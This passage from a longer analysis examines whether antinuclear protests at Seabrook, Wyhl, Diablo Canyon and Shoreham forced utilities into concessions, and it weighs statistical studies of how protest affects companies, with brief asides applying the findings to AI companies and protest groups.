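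By the end of 1979 buyers had committed to take 12 of the 22 per cent of Seabrook that Public Service had first offered, and about 3 per cent more from a second round. These sales would cut the company's share from 50 per cent to about 35, but they needed regulators' approval. In Massachusetts the attorney general was contesting other Seabrook purchases on the ground that the buyers did not need the power. Until the regulators finished, perhaps not before 1981, Public Service had to keep paying half of every construction bill. It expected to need about $200 million in new permanent financing in 1980 alone.

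The company considered postponing the second reactor for up to four years. This would have reduced its need for outside money by $27 million in 1980 and $33 million in 1981, but the company estimated that it would add $740 million to the cost of the whole project.

### Blocking the New York Stock Exchange

Some campaigners took their protest to financiers on Wall Street. Politics Outdoors' *Took it to Wall Street* (2011), a participant's recollection, describes a legal demonstration on Sunday 28 October 1979 and civil disobedience the next day. Clamshell organised the protest with a broad coalition of other groups. The organisers wanted the stock exchange to stop trading in the shares of 61 companies involved in nuclear power.

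McKibben and Tyson (1979), in *Police Arrest 1002 Anti-Nuke Protesters At Wall St. Rally*, put the crowd at more than 4,000. Police arrested 1,002 people, released 757 with a summons and held the other 245 overnight. Truthout's *Occupy Wall Street, 1979*, by two of those arrested, gives a total of 1,045 arrests. Police were still processing a backlog of prisoners when the first count appeared.

The blockade did not stop trading, which opened at 10 o'clock to cheers from the floor. The exchange had told its staff to come in two hours early and paid them overtime. Those who came later stepped over the protesters, crawled under barricades or let police lift them across, and a spokesman said absenteeism was no higher than usual. Volume was lower than normal, at 22 million shares, but another spokesman called this a coincidence. He had checked some of the companies on the protesters' list and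 found, for example, that General Electric's share price had not changed. A broker pointed out that people with money could phone in their orders.

The organisers had hoped to close the exchange, but many still called the day a success because it drew television and newspaper coverage of the links between nuclear power and finance. McKibben (1979), in *New York Takes Stock Of Anti-Nuclear Protest*, judged that they had "failed tactically". There is no sign that they changed any lender's mind. Two months later, in the prospectus, Public Service warned investors about the loss of CWIP, the disappointing share sales and the slow approvals. It also said it would apply to list the new bonds on the New York Stock Exchange.

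### From the bond vote to bankruptcy

In 1981, according to Clamshell Alliance, Public Service asked the state to authorize $500 million of bonds that electricity customers would repay. Governor Gallen supported the measure and the state Senate passed it, but the House rejected it by 168 votes to 167. The alliance is the only source for the one-vote margin. If the account is right, Gallen was now willing to make customers responsible for the company's debts, though he had earlier refused to let it charge them for interest.

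Public Service kept building after it lost the vote. It found money elsewhere, and its investment in the first reactor rose from $446 million at the end of 1981 to $854 million two years later. According to a dissenting judge in *Appeal of Public Service Co* (1982), the utility commission had approved new financing on the understanding that the company would reduce its ownership share. When the commission found no progress, it tried to bar the company from spending newly raised money on the second reactor.

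In April 1984 Public Service could no longer pay its share of the bills. Work stopped and 5,200 people lost their jobs. Clamshell Alliance describes some of them lining up for unemployment benefits at the Portsmouth armory, where the state had held protesters in 1977. The alliance's short account then skips to the bankruptcy, but the halt lasted only about two months. The company sold some $90 million of short-term securities, and hundreds of workers went back. Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant in N.H. Gets OK* reports that in 1986 the state's Supreme Court voted three to two to uphold a larger bond sale to finish the plant.

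Builders essentially completed the first reactor in October 1986. It then stood idle for more than three years, mainly because of the dispute over evacuating the area. The project's cost rose by $50 million a month during that time, and Public Service still could not charge customers for any of it.

In August 1987 Public Service asked for an emergency increase of $71 million a year, or 15 per cent. The commission agreed that the company was running out of cash and that investors would not provide more, but it found no way round the ban. To raise the money through the return on existing assets, it would have had to allow shareholders a return of 52 per cent before tax adjustments. Meanwhile, some lenders were trying to take charge. The Christian Science Monitor's *Seabrook's chief owner fights bankruptcy on many fronts* reports that in December 1987 Public Service obtained a court order to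 stop one group of bondholders from meeting to discuss reorganising the company.

The state's Supreme Court upheld the ban on 26 January 1988. Batchelder wrote that investors had accepted the risk of an idle plant in exchange for higher returns, and that the company wanted to shift that risk to customers now that the investment had gone wrong. "Essentially, the company seeks a bailout," he wrote. Two days later Public Service filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation. The Los Angeles Times' *Utility Claims Bankruptcy as Seabrook Delays Mount* called the company the first major investor-owned utility to file for bankruptcy since the Great Depression. Two electric cooperatives with small shares in Seabrook also went bankrupt.

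Customers bore some of the cost. Late in 1988 Public Service proposed to move under federal regulation, where it could charge for Seabrook even if the reactor never ran. It also proposed to raise rates by 30 to 40 per cent over three to five years. State officials opposed this, according to the Los Angeles Times article *New Hampshire Utility Attempts to Reorganize*. In November 1989 the state agreed to let Northeast Utilities take over Public Service for $2.3 billion. Average basic rates would rise by 5.5 per cent a year for seven years from January 1990, which compounds to about 45 per cent.

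In *Appeal of Richards* (1991), the Supreme Court of New Hampshire dismissed complaints from shareholders who thought the rate increases were too low and from a customers' group that thought they were too high. Robert Backus, who had fought Seabrook's cooling system, represented the customers. Thomas Rath, who had offered Clamshell its legal rally in 1978, argued for the companies.

### Conflicting costs and dates

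Published cost figures for Seabrook range from less than $1 billion to almost $7 billion, largely because they refer to different dates and sometimes cover different numbers of reactors.

| Date | Estimated or actual cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | About $0.9 billion | Both reactors |
| 1976 | About $2 billion | Both reactors |
| March 1979 | $2.6 billion | Both reactors |
| March 1980 | $3.2 billion | Both reactors |
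| 1986 | $4.3–4.5 billion | The first reactor at completion |
| 1990 | $6.2–7 billion | The project when the first reactor began operating |

Estimates of Seabrook's cost by 1990 vary. WVCB's *25 years later, Seabrook remains pivotal in nuclear debate* gives $6.2 billion, Clamshell Alliance $6.5 billion and RE Magazine's *A Nightmare Named Seabrook* $6.6 billion, while Kreis says nearly $7 billion. As a rough check, adding $50 million for each of the 44 months between October 1986 and June 1990 to the $4.3–4.5 billion cost at completion gives $6.5–6.7 billion. About $6.5 billion is therefore a reasonable round figure, and roughly a third of it accumulated after construction ended.

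RE Magazine dates the start-up to June 1990 and WVCB dates commercial operation to August. The dates probably mark two stages of the same opening, since a new reactor runs for some time before its owners declare it ready for regular service.

Sources give three dates for the second reactor's cancellation. The Hampton history says that Public Service decided to cancel it in 1983, other accounts say that the owners cancelled it in 1984, and WVCB says 1986. Public Service could not have cancelled it alone, because even postponing the reactor required the consent of owners holding 75 per cent of the project, and the company never held more than half. Most likely, Public Service decided in 1983 and the owners together cancelled the reactor in 1984, when it was about a quarter built and some $800 million had been spent. The first reactor was completed in 1986, so WVCB may have confused the two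 events.

### Was it the campaigners or the company?

Bupp's history, subtitled *A Case Study in Mismanagement*, blames both the company and its regulators. Public Service had planned for electricity demand to grow by 7 per cent a year, doubling in about a decade, but growth had levelled off by 1979. The company attributed much of the cost increase announced in March 1980 to design changes required after Three Mile Island. High interest rates made every delay more expensive, and by 1987 the commission put the company's cost of debt at 15.28 per cent. The Concord Monitor reported that even Governor John Sununu, who supported the plant, blamed mismanagement for part of the increase when the estimate reached $6.9 billion.

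The order of events favours this explanation. The cost estimate had more than doubled by 1976, before Clamshell's first large occupation and well before New Hampshire banned CWIP. Utilities also abandoned half-built reactors in states that had no such ban.

Public Service also had a long time to change course. It had invested $214 million in the first reactor by the end of April 1979, a week before the ban took effect, and $1.77 billion by the end of 1987. So it invested nearly nine tenths of the money after it knew that it could not charge customers until the plant ran. Bupp thinks that the managers made their truly costly decisions after 1980, when they had clear warnings and in effect risked the company on finishing the plant.

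The ban, which opponents had helped to win, made Seabrook harder to finance, but it may also have encouraged that bet by making the plant harder to abandon. In June 1984, in the case that Souter decided, the court ruled that a utility could not charge customers for an abandoned plant either. Public Service had sought to recover $15.9 million it lost on a cancelled reactor in Massachusetts. Its investment in the first Seabrook reactor was then approaching $1.1 billion. If it gave up, its investors could expect to lose most of that, whereas finishing the plant offered some chance of getting the money back.

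Under Bupp's explanation, the campaigners still bear some responsibility. The three years of uncertainty over the cooling system, which he counts as a regulatory failure, came largely from the Seacoast Anti-Pollution League's appeals. He also says that the political fight over CWIP seriously weakened the owners' finances. When Public Service filed for bankruptcy, it cited the size of its investment, the delay in licensing and the CWIP ban, but not its own decisions. Opponents had contributed to both the delay and the ban.

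By 1987, charging customers for construction work in progress (CWIP) might not have saved the utility. Its $71 million emergency request was based on only about a quarter of its investment in the first reactor. At the same rate, a charge on the whole $1.77 billion would have come to about $270 million a year and raised bills by more than half, an increase any commission would have hesitated to approve. An earlier and steadier charge would have helped more. In Georgia, a 2009 law put the financing costs of two new reactors directly into customers' bills. Kreis notes that the price of those reactors doubled to $28 billion and the main contractor went bankrupt. The Georgia utility kept building, and both reactors now run.

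Public Service sold part of its share and gave up the second reactor, as opponents had wanted. It did so because legislators had cut off a source of cash, town utilities would not buy and investors would not lend enough. The campaigners' strongest claim to credit is for the lost sales in Massachusetts, where their members could vote on the purchase. Ed Brown, who led the effort to finish the plant, later acknowledged that the protests had made other companies consider whether a new reactor was worth the cost.

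## Wyhl, Diablo Canyon and Shoreham: three other occupied sites

Campaigners occupied or blockaded several other reactor sites in the 1970s and early 1980s, with different results. At Wyhl, in West Germany, the planned reactor was never built. At Diablo Canyon, in California, the first reactor started more than three years later than the company had expected. At Shoreham, on Long Island, the utility finished its plant and then gave it up. Politicians and regulators decided the outcome in all three places, but the protesters had far more influence on them at Wyhl than at Diablo Canyon.

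### Wyhl: a builder partly owned by the state

Badenwerk, Baden's regional electricity company, first planned its reactor at Breisach, a town on the Rhine beside the vineyards of the Kaiserstuhl hills. In the summer of 1972, winegrowers began to object that steam from the cooling towers would make the air damper and block the sunlight their grapes needed. *Geschichte und Heimat* (2003), Engels's history of the conflict, reports that many of them had just spent heavily, with state help, on reshaping their slopes for machinery. More than 65,000 people signed a petition, and the state government shelved the plan because an election was coming. An opponent's account in *Environmentalists Protest the Building of a Nuclear Power Plant in Wyhl* (German History in Documents and Images) adds that the growers had threatened not to vote.

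The mayor of Wyhl, a village of 2,700 people on the other side of the hills, then offered a site there. He hoped for jobs and enough tax revenue to build an indoor swimming pool and new roads. In January 1975 residents voted by 55 per cent to sell the village-owned land to the company. Their choice was not entirely free, because the state government had announced that it would expropriate the land if they refused. Unlike Seabrook's voters, Wyhl's backed their plant, and most of the resistance came from neighbouring villages, which joined lawsuits against it.

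It is hard to say whether the Wyhl protesters were opposing a company or a government. The Global Nonviolent Action Database describes the state of Baden-Württemberg as a part-owner of Badenwerk, and the state's premier, Hans Filbinger, sat on the company's supervisory board. Gassert's *Kernenergie akzeptabel für die Bevölkerung machen* explains that in West Germany, industry built the reactors and the states licensed them. The same government therefore owned part of the applicant, ruled on its application and commanded the police who would guard its building site. When the state held the legally required public hearing in 1974, objectors complained that the chairman was biased. On the second day they walked out, carrying a coffin inscribed "The Death of Democracy?"

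The Wyhl protesters had a successful example across the Rhine. In September 1974 French and German protesters occupied the site of a lead works at Marckolsheim, in Alsace, and in January 1975 the company gave it up.

### Nine months on the building site

On the morning of 18 February 1975, about 300 local people, mostly middle-aged farmers and winegrowers, walked to the clearing at Wyhl where construction had just begun. Some climbed onto the machines, and within an hour all work had stopped, according to Milder's *The New Watch on the Rhine* (2013). Opponents had been threatening for six months to occupy the site, but participants liked to call the occupation spontaneous, which also helped them answer the charge that they had planned to break the law.

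Police cleared the site two days later. That weekend about 25,000 people demonstrated nearby, and some broke through the police line and took the site back. Engels thinks they may have succeeded because discipline had slipped among the police, many of whom came from the area and disliked the job. A few days later one officer complained in a newspaper, under his own name, that his superiors had used the police as cannon fodder.

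The protesters held the site for about nine months. The surrounding villages took turns guarding it, so the occupation had a steady supply of people who could go home to work. The protesters built a large wooden hut and ran a people's college there, with more than 60 courses, lectures and debates. The state tried to portray the occupiers as radicals from elsewhere, but the police could see that many of them were local winegrowers. A Battelle Institute poll found that three quarters of the local population opposed the plant.

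For the first month, the occupation was the main thing stopping construction. In March, the administrative court in Freiburg ordered a temporary halt in a case brought by several municipalities and residents. The occupiers stayed anyway, and the state government eventually negotiated with them. Under an agreement reached at the start of 1976, the government dropped its proceedings against the protesters, suspended building and commissioned new expert reports. In return, the citizens' groups left the site and promised not to break the law again.

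This agreement was a concession, since the government made a binding commitment directly to the people occupying the land to do things it had refused to do a year earlier. Seabrook's occupiers never won anything comparable from Public Service. However, the agreement only postponed the plant.

### Why the Wyhl plant was never built

In March 1977 the Freiburg court ruled the construction licence unlawful because of shortcomings in the reactor's design. Higher courts overturned the ruling over the following years, and the Federal Administrative Court upheld the licence in its final judgment on 19 December 1985. Rülle-Hengesbach's *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, in which a lawyer argues a later reactor case, cites that date.

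By then the state government no longer wanted the plant. In 1983 Filbinger's successor, Lothar Späth, had announced that Wyhl would not be needed before 1993. Later governments never revived the project, and the site has been a nature reserve since 1995. The state government's political choice therefore decided the outcome, because the courts were no longer blocking the plant.

Lower demand for electricity made that choice easier. Planners had expected demand to grow by 7 per cent a year, the same rate Public Service had assumed in New Hampshire, and wanted eight nuclear plants by 1990. In February 1975 Filbinger told the state parliament that without Wyhl the first lights would go out by the end of the decade, but this did not happen.

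But demand cannot be the whole explanation, because the reactors at Brokdorf and Grohnde in northern Germany both opened in the mid-1980s despite the same national surplus of power. Protesters had tried to occupy those sites too, and the attempts turned into pitched battles with the police. Wyhl differed in that construction had barely started. The occupation and the lawsuits held it at that stage until, as Engels puts it, the whole German nuclear programme began to falter. Späth could then abandon a clearing in a wood, whereas Public Service had spent more than $850 million on its first reactor alone by 1983.

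The protesters could also still bring more than 10,000 people to a demonstration in 1982, seven years after the occupation began. This gave the state government, which had already moved the reactor once to protect itself at an election, a reason not to pursue the project.

Milder gives two reasons why activists who admired Wyhl found it hard to copy. Its organisers had spent years building alliances and holding smaller protests before occupying the site, and the police had learned from Wyhl how to defend a site. The Seabrook campaigners, who had taken Wyhl as their model, faced the same two problems. Many of them came from other states, and New Hampshire put up better fences after 1977.

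Gassert reports that surveys in the 1970s showed more West Germans supported nuclear power than opposed it, and that opposition rose strongly only in the affected regions. Manfred Wörner, a member of the federal parliament from Filbinger's party, argued that if the government gave way at Wyhl, it would achieve nothing anywhere else. The success of the Brokdorf and Grohnde plants shows that he was wrong.

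### Diablo Canyon: a blockade and a reversed drawing

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), an investor-owned utility, was building two reactors at Diablo Canyon on the central California coast. A local women's group, Mothers for Peace, had been fighting the licence since the early 1970s. Three of its members acted as their own lawyers until the group hired a law firm in October 1976, according to Mothers for Peace's *Our History*. In August 1977 the group's attorney blocked PG&E's attempt to get an interim licence. The discovery of an offshore earthquake fault had also made it much harder for PG&E to show that the plant was safe.

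In May 1977 activists formed the Abalone Alliance, named after the shellfish that had died in large numbers when PG&E first flushed hot water through the plant's pipes. The alliance copied Clamshell's affinity groups and staged its first blockades that year. In February 1979 it announced that it would blockade the plant as soon as the company got an operating licence. Young and Evanoff (1981) recall in *The Diablo Canyon Blockade 1981*, the alliance's own account, that nobody paid much attention at the time. By September 1981, when the licence was imminent, the company and several police agencies were preparing as thoroughly as the protesters.

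The blockade lasted about two weeks. Police made 1,901 arrests, more than at Seabrook in 1977, but preparations at the plant continued. While the protesters were still there, the NRC approved a licence to load fuel and test the first reactor at up to 5 per cent of full power. The Los Angeles Times retrospective *‘You Learn to Live With It’* calls the blockade "weird, silly, sometimes poignant and wholly ineffective".

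Then a PG&E engineer found a mistake. The two reactor buildings were mirror images, but the company's earthquake consultants had assumed they were identical. In March 1977 PG&E had given the consultants diagrams of part of the second building to calculate how strongly it would shake. They labelled their results as applying to the first building, and PG&E used those results to design pipe supports there as though the building faced the other way.

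Dircks, in *Abnormal Occurrence Recommendation*, an NRC report on the errors, traces how the news travelled.

| Date in 1981 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 September | The NRC authorises the low-power licence, and the engineer becomes suspicious of the diagrams |
| 22 September | NRC staff issue the licence |
| 25 September | Senior managers contact the consultants, who confirm that the diagrams were wrong |
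| 27 September | The plant superintendent tells the NRC's inspector on the site |
| 28 and 30 September | PG&E reports the error in writing |
| 19 November | The NRC suspends the licence |

PG&E had to modify 31 pipe supports. The mistake also led the company and the NRC to look for others, and they found many. Some of the calculations used outdated figures, and two devices meant to protect small pipes in an earthquake had never been designed or installed. Lochbaum (2012), in *Fission Stories #100*, describes five air-conditioning units near the top of the reactor building that weighed 150,000 pounds each, though the designers had thought they weighed 45,000.

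### Did the blockade help to find the error?

The timing has encouraged people to connect the two events. Pacific Standard's *The No Nukes That Turned to Slow Nukes* dates PG&E's disclosure of the error to the day the last protesters gave up. The Press' *More flaws in new N-plant* (1981) places the discovery shortly after the blockade ended. The NRC's dates are more reliable because investigators compiled them from inside the company. They put the discovery in the middle of the blockade and the disclosure near its end.

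The engineer was working on the second reactor, where PG&E was checking its pipes against what it had actually built. The NRC had required that check in a 1979 bulletin, so the company would have had to do it even without the protest. There is also no evidence that the blockade delayed fuel loading long enough for the error to be found. PG&E got its licence only on 22 September and promised to postpone loading once it knew about the error.

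The protest might have influenced how severely the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reacted. The Economist's *Nuclear reactor's licence suspended after faults found* calls this the first licence the agency had ever suspended. One commissioner, Thomas Roberts, dissented. He agreed that an outside firm should check the design, but argued that there was little danger to the public because the reactor contained no fuel and PG&E had promised in writing not to load any. A commission under less public scrutiny might have accepted that promise. But the NRC's *Order Suspending License* (1981) attributes the suspension to the errors, which contradicted statements in PG&E's application, and says the commissioners would not have approved the licence if they had known about them.

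Opponents who had taken part in the licensing hearings got something more definite. The order gave them and the governor of California 15 days to comment on PG&E's choice of outside reviewer and another 15 to comment on the review plan. Roberts objected to this as well. This modest gain went to the people with a lawyer in the case rather than to the people blocking the road, though the two groups overlapped.

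The suspension delayed the plant but did not stop it. In March 1984 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's appeal board decided the remaining questions about design checks in PG&E's favour, with one condition on a cooling system. The commissioners reinstated the low-power licence and completed their review of the full-power licence that August, and the first reactor entered commercial service on 7 May 1985. Lochbaum estimates that PG&E spent a further $1.6 billion during the delay. The errors in its own drawings therefore cost the company far more than the blockade did, and it never made a concession to the blockaders.

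### Shoreham: a march, and then an evacuation plan

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), an electric utility, started building a single reactor at Shoreham, on the north shore of Long Island, in 1973. The Shad Alliance, another group modelled on Clamshell, organised a march to the site on 3 June 1979. About 18,000 people came, some 500 climbed the fence, and police made 571 arrests. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had happened less than ten weeks earlier, so the turnout reflected public fear of another accident as well as the alliance's skill at organising.

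LILCO kept building for five years after the march and completed the reactor in 1984. The company was eventually thwarted by a requirement that had barely existed when the protesters climbed its fence.

Before Three Mile Island, regulators paid little attention to evacuation because they assumed that a properly designed and operated reactor would make it unnecessary. In 1980 Congress told the NRC to require an emergency plan before it licensed a new plant, and the agency issued detailed rules that August. A plan had to cover a zone of about ten miles around the reactor, where people might breathe in radioactive material, and a second zone of about 50 miles, where it might contaminate food. Before granting a licence, the NRC had to find "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in an emergency.

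A utility could not easily meet this requirement on its own. It could buy sirens and draw maps, but it had no authority to close roads or order people out of their homes. The rules set 16 standards for a plan, most of which assumed close cooperation between the company, the state and the local government. If officials refused, the company might be able to show that protective measures were possible, but it would struggle to show that anyone would carry them out.

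Whether anyone meant to give local governments a veto is disputed. The nuclear industry warned at the time that the rules would create one, and in 1980 the NRC acknowledged a "potential restriction of plant operation" by state and local officials. The agency later stressed the word "potential" and pointed to a clause in the 1980 law that let it consider a utility's plan if there was no acceptable state or local one. Congress had included the clause so that a company would not suffer for a government's failure to plan. On paper, this meant there was no veto, but until the clause was tested, a government's refusal to plan could still keep a finished plant closed.

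Suffolk County, which contains Shoreham, refused to take part in emergency planning in 1983 because it concluded that it could not evacuate its residents safely. Long Island is narrow, and people living east of the plant would have had to drive past it to reach the rest of the state. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, supported the county and kept state officials out of the planning too.

LILCO responded with its own plan, in which its employees would do much of the work of the missing officials. The county then tried to prevent a rehearsal by making it a crime to play the part of a county official in an emergency test without the county's approval. In February 1986, a federal court struck down that law in *Long Island Lighting Co. v. County of Suffolk* (Environmental Law Reporter) because it interfered with federal control over nuclear safety. LILCO could hold its rehearsal, but it still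 had no government willing to work with it.

### Seabrook and the rule change of 1987

Massachusetts used the same power against Seabrook. The plant was in New Hampshire, but its ten-mile zone included several Massachusetts towns. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, Governor Michael Dukakis announced that his state would not submit an evacuation plan. He and Cuomo argued that no plan could guarantee a safe escape.

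The refusal came a month before the first Seabrook reactor was essentially complete, and it started the dispute that kept the plant idle for more than three years. The delay hurt Public Service far more than any of the occupations did, and it helped push the company into bankruptcy.

The NRC had already begun to limit the veto. In a 1986 decision about Shoreham, it set out what became known as the realism doctrine. This rested on two assumptions:

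- In a real emergency, state and local officials would do their best to protect people, whatever they had said beforehand.
- Having no plan of their own, they would follow the utility's.

In February 1987 the agency proposed to write this approach into its rules. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Acts to Bypass Local Veto of A-Plants* explains that a company could get a licence without state and local cooperation, provided its plan could reasonably be expected to work if the authorities responded to an accident. That March, The Harvard Crimson's *Dukakis to Fight Nuclear Rule* reported that Dukakis had promised to fight the change.

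Opponents and an unknown number of supporters sent the NRC more than 11,000 individual letters, about 27,000 form letters and petitions with some 16,300 signatures. The agency called the response unprecedented. In August the House of Representatives voted 261 to 160 against an amendment that would have exempted Shoreham and Seabrook, the only two plants then affected. The commissioners approved the rule unanimously in late October, and it took effect on 3 December.

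The strongest objection to the rule was that officials who tried their best might still fail if they had never rehearsed, and that an evacuation also depends on people who do not take orders from a governor. Teachers near Seabrook had announced that they would not take part in one, according to Education Week's *N.R.C. Acts on Nuclear Plant Evacuations* (1987). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission conceded that a utility's plan would probably protect people less well than a plan with full government cooperation, but held that it could still be adequate and promised to judge each case separately.

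Massachusetts, New York, several towns and the Seacoast Anti-Pollution League, which had earlier fought Seabrook's cooling system, challenged the NRC in court and lost in September 1988. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Massachusetts v. United States* (1989), the judges found it reasonable to expect that officials facing a real accident would use the only plan available. They noted that none of the challengers seriously disputed the first of the two assumptions, that officials would try to help.

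The rule let a state challenge the second assumption, but its example was awkward for Dukakis. A state could show that it would not follow the company's plan by producing an adequate plan of its own, which would have given the plant what it needed for its licence. The court said other kinds of evidence might also be enough, but refusing to plan was no longer sufficient by itself.

Seabrook's owners wrote a plan for the Massachusetts towns, and in March 1990 the NRC approved a full-power licence. Dukakis had delayed the reactor and made it far more expensive, but federal regulators had taken away his power to stop it.

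### Why Shoreham closed and Seabrook opened

The rule change alone does not explain why the two plants ended differently, because it applied to both. The NRC granted Shoreham a full-power licence too, in April 1989, over the objections of the state and the county. LILCO could legally have run the reactor, but it closed the plant because it was making a deal with Cuomo.

Under that deal, completed in 1989, LILCO agreed never to operate Shoreham commercially and to sell it to a state authority for one dollar. In return, New York let the company recover most of the plant's $6 billion cost from its customers. The reactor had run only in low-power tests, and its new owner dismantled it.

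| | Shoreham | Seabrook |
|---|---|---|
| Governments that refused to plan | Suffolk County and New York | Massachusetts |
| State where the plant stood | Opposed it | Supported it |
| State that set the main owner's prices | New York | New Hampshire |
| Full-power licence | April 1989 | March 1990 |
| Result | Closed by agreement | Began operating in 1990 |

Cuomo had much more to bargain with than Dukakis. His state set LILCO's electricity prices, so it could offer the company money and put pressure on it if it refused. In 1986 New York had also created a public power authority that could take over the utility. Dukakis could withhold an evacuation plan, but he had no say over what Public Service charged in New Hampshire, whose governor wanted the reactor running.

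Protest plausibly helped close Shoreham, mainly through the work of some two dozen local groups that spent years turning residents and their elected officials against the reactor. The 1979 march and the people who climbed the fence did not close it by themselves, since construction continued for years afterwards and the plant closed a decade later. County legislators would hardly have refused to plan for an emergency, or risked a long fight with LILCO, the island's electricity company, if most voters had wanted the plant. Two nuclear accidents also contributed to the closure, as did LILCO's decision to keep building while costs rose and growth in demand slowed.

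The pressure that worked was therefore indirect, passing from residents to the county and the governor, and from them to the company. LILCO's promise never to run the plant was the largest concession by any of these four utilities, but the company's customers, including many who had opposed the reactor, paid for most of it through their electricity bills.

Public Service had no such exit, because New Hampshire did not let a utility charge customers for an abandoned plant.

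## What statistical studies of protest against companies have found

Shoreham and Seabrook show how pressure can reach a utility, but two famous cases are not enough to tell how often protest changes what companies do. Researchers have therefore compared hundreds of reactors and companies, and those that faced more protest or public disapproval often fared differently from the others. It has been much harder to show that protest was the reason.

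### Protests and the returns that regulators allowed

*Activist Protest Spillovers into the Regulatory Domain* (Fremeth, Holburn and Piazza, 2022) compared antinuclear protests against US utilities with the returns that regulators later allowed those utilities to earn. It found that protests led to lower allowed returns, which could cost a utility money even if its reactor went ahead. The protesters had been trying to stop reactors and had not asked for lower returns.

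Fremeth and colleagues argue that a protest makes regulators look harder at a company, and so more likely to catch it breaking rules. Regulators may also judge the company more harshly, especially if it already had a poor reputation, or get tougher on unrelated matters to show that they are protecting the public. The effect was larger where political institutions shared the protesters' goals and regulators sympathised with them.

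To see what a small cut is worth, suppose a commission lowers a utility's allowed return from 10 to 9.93 per cent. On $1 billion of assets, the company loses:

$1,000,000,000 × 0.0007 = $700,000 a year

The loss recurs every year until the commission changes the rate, but it is tiny compared with the cost of delaying a reactor. While the finished plant at Seabrook stood idle, its cost rose by that yearly amount about every ten hours. Even a cut of a full percentage point, worth $10 million a year, would have been less than the cost of a week's delay.

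A lower return puts indirect pressure on a company, but it is not a concession, because the company has not changed its conduct. It is also hard to be sure that the protests caused the lower return. A reactor that runs far over budget may draw protests and separately give the commission a reason to be strict. Not every commission reacted this way. New Hampshire's commission raised Public Service's allowed return in 1980 to make up for the CWIP ban.

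The effect of protest also seems to depend on how much discretion regulators have. Grandy and Hiatt (2023) studied how radical protesters campaigning alongside moderate ones affected the licensing of hydroelectric plants between 1987 and 2019, according to Walton College's *The Business and Politics of Radical Protest*. The presence of radicals helped activists achieve at least some of their goals when agencies had wide discretion, but agencies were less responsive when the law left them little choice.

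### Public disapproval and abandoned reactors

In *Categorical Stigma and Firm Disengagement* (2015), Piazza and Perretti tested whether utilities were more likely to cancel reactors, the concession antinuclear protesters most wanted, when public disapproval of nuclear power was strong. They studied 214 US reactors that utilities completed or cancelled between 1970 and 2000. To measure disapproval, Piazza classified about 5,700 New York Times articles on civilian nuclear power as positive, negative or neutral. Each year's score was the share of articles from the previous three years that were negative.

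Utilities were more likely to cancel when the negative share was high. The details come from Piazza (2016), in *Firm Behavior and the Emergence of Activism in Stigmatized Industries*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study. When the negative share rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varied, the chance of cancellation rose by about 13 percentage points. (The thesis calls this a change in the odds, but the coefficients fit a change in probability.)

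Utilities were less likely to cancel nuclear projects if nuclear plants made up a large share of their generating units. Piazza and Perretti think these companies saw nuclear power as central to their identity. If AI companies behave similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic would be harder for protesters to influence than Google, which has other large businesses.

Disapproval had less effect when media coverage was heavy. It added about 20 percentage points to the chance of cancellation when newspapers wrote little about nuclear power, but only about 5 when they wrote a lot. Snoeren writes in *When Too Much Is Too Much*, a summary for Bocconi University, that the effect could even turn negative. The proposed explanation is that people get used to bad news or stop taking it in, so a company that survives the first wave of criticism faces less pressure from the next.

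That may be right, but heavy coverage was also concentrated in particular years. The amount of coverage correlated at 0.81 with whether the Three Mile Island accident had happened yet, and at 0.86 with the price of oil (1 would be a perfect match). This makes it difficult to separate the effect of boredom with the news from the effects of everything else that was different after 1979.

A more serious problem is that the measure of disapproval is national, so every reactor whose fate a utility decided in the same year gets the same score. Any other national change at the time could produce the same pattern. Piazza and Perretti adjusted for coal and oil prices and for Three Mile Island, but not for interest rates or growth in electricity demand, which mattered a great deal at Seabrook.

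The measure also counted economic bad news. One of Piazza's examples of a negative article, about Shoreham, reports that experts expected reactor construction to end because of "rising costs and a reduction in the growth of the demand for power". Such articles would predict cancellations even if utilities ignored public opinion.

Piazza and Perretti checked whether utilities had simply cancelled the most expensive reactors, and found no significant difference in cost between the cancelled reactors and the others. But they could estimate costs for only 84 reactors, of which utilities had cancelled ten, and the estimates excluded interest, so the check could easily have missed a real difference.

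The study also includes a separate count of antinuclear protests in each reactor's state over the previous two years. In the main version of the full model, utilities cancelled significantly fewer reactors in states with more protests, the opposite of what would be expected if protests led directly to cancellations. In three alternative versions, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero. Protests probably did not save reactors. Seabrook attracted large protests because Public Service kept building, and a few such cases would be enough to produce the negative relationship.

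Piazza and Perretti left out reactors that state governments or courts had stopped, including two at Jamesport, on Long Island, which New York rejected in 1980. This was reasonable because they were studying companies' own decisions, but it excludes some of the cases where indirect pressure may have worked best.

### Which protests came before cancellations

Another chapter of the thesis, written with Dan Wang, looks at the protests themselves. A version appeared as *Claim Specialization, Tactical Diversity and the Protest Environment* (2020). Piazza and Wang matched each of 341 antinuclear protests between 1960 and 1995 with every unfinished reactor within 100 miles. Using the resulting 1,169 protest-reactor pairs, they estimated how likely the utility was to cancel the reactor as time passed.

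Cancellation was more likely after protests that made few demands unrelated to nuclear power or that combined several tactics. Combining tactics helped most when the protesters stuck to the nuclear issue. Cancellation was less likely where other protests nearby had raised many different causes or had concentrated on a few. Piazza and Wang explain these results by arguing that the public has limited attention and that a protest with many grievances divides it. On that theory, Stop the AI Race was sensible to organise its March 2026 rallies around a single demand.

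The matching of protests to reactors is rough. Most of the protests took place in cities rather than at reactor sites, so one march in New York could count as a success against several reactors that the marchers never mentioned. The 1,169 pairs also contain much less information than 1,169 independent pairs would, because the same protests and reactors appear repeatedly.

Piazza and Wang tried to rule out that some hidden feature of a reactor explained both the number of demands and the cancellation. They predicted the number of demands from the length of the newspaper article about the protest, then used that prediction in place of the actual number. This works only if article length has no other connection with cancellation, which is doubtful. A long article might itself put pressure on a utility, and a reporter might write more about a reactor that was already in trouble.

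In a simpler comparison from the same study, utilities were significantly more likely to cancel reactors that had at least one protest within 100 miles, while a nearby nuclear accident made no clear difference. This comparison did not adjust for any other factors, which may explain why it seems to contradict the finding about protests in the same state. Many of the protests were in the Northeast, while the South had many planned reactors and few protests, and utilities in the two regions may have differed in many other ways.

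### Falls in share prices

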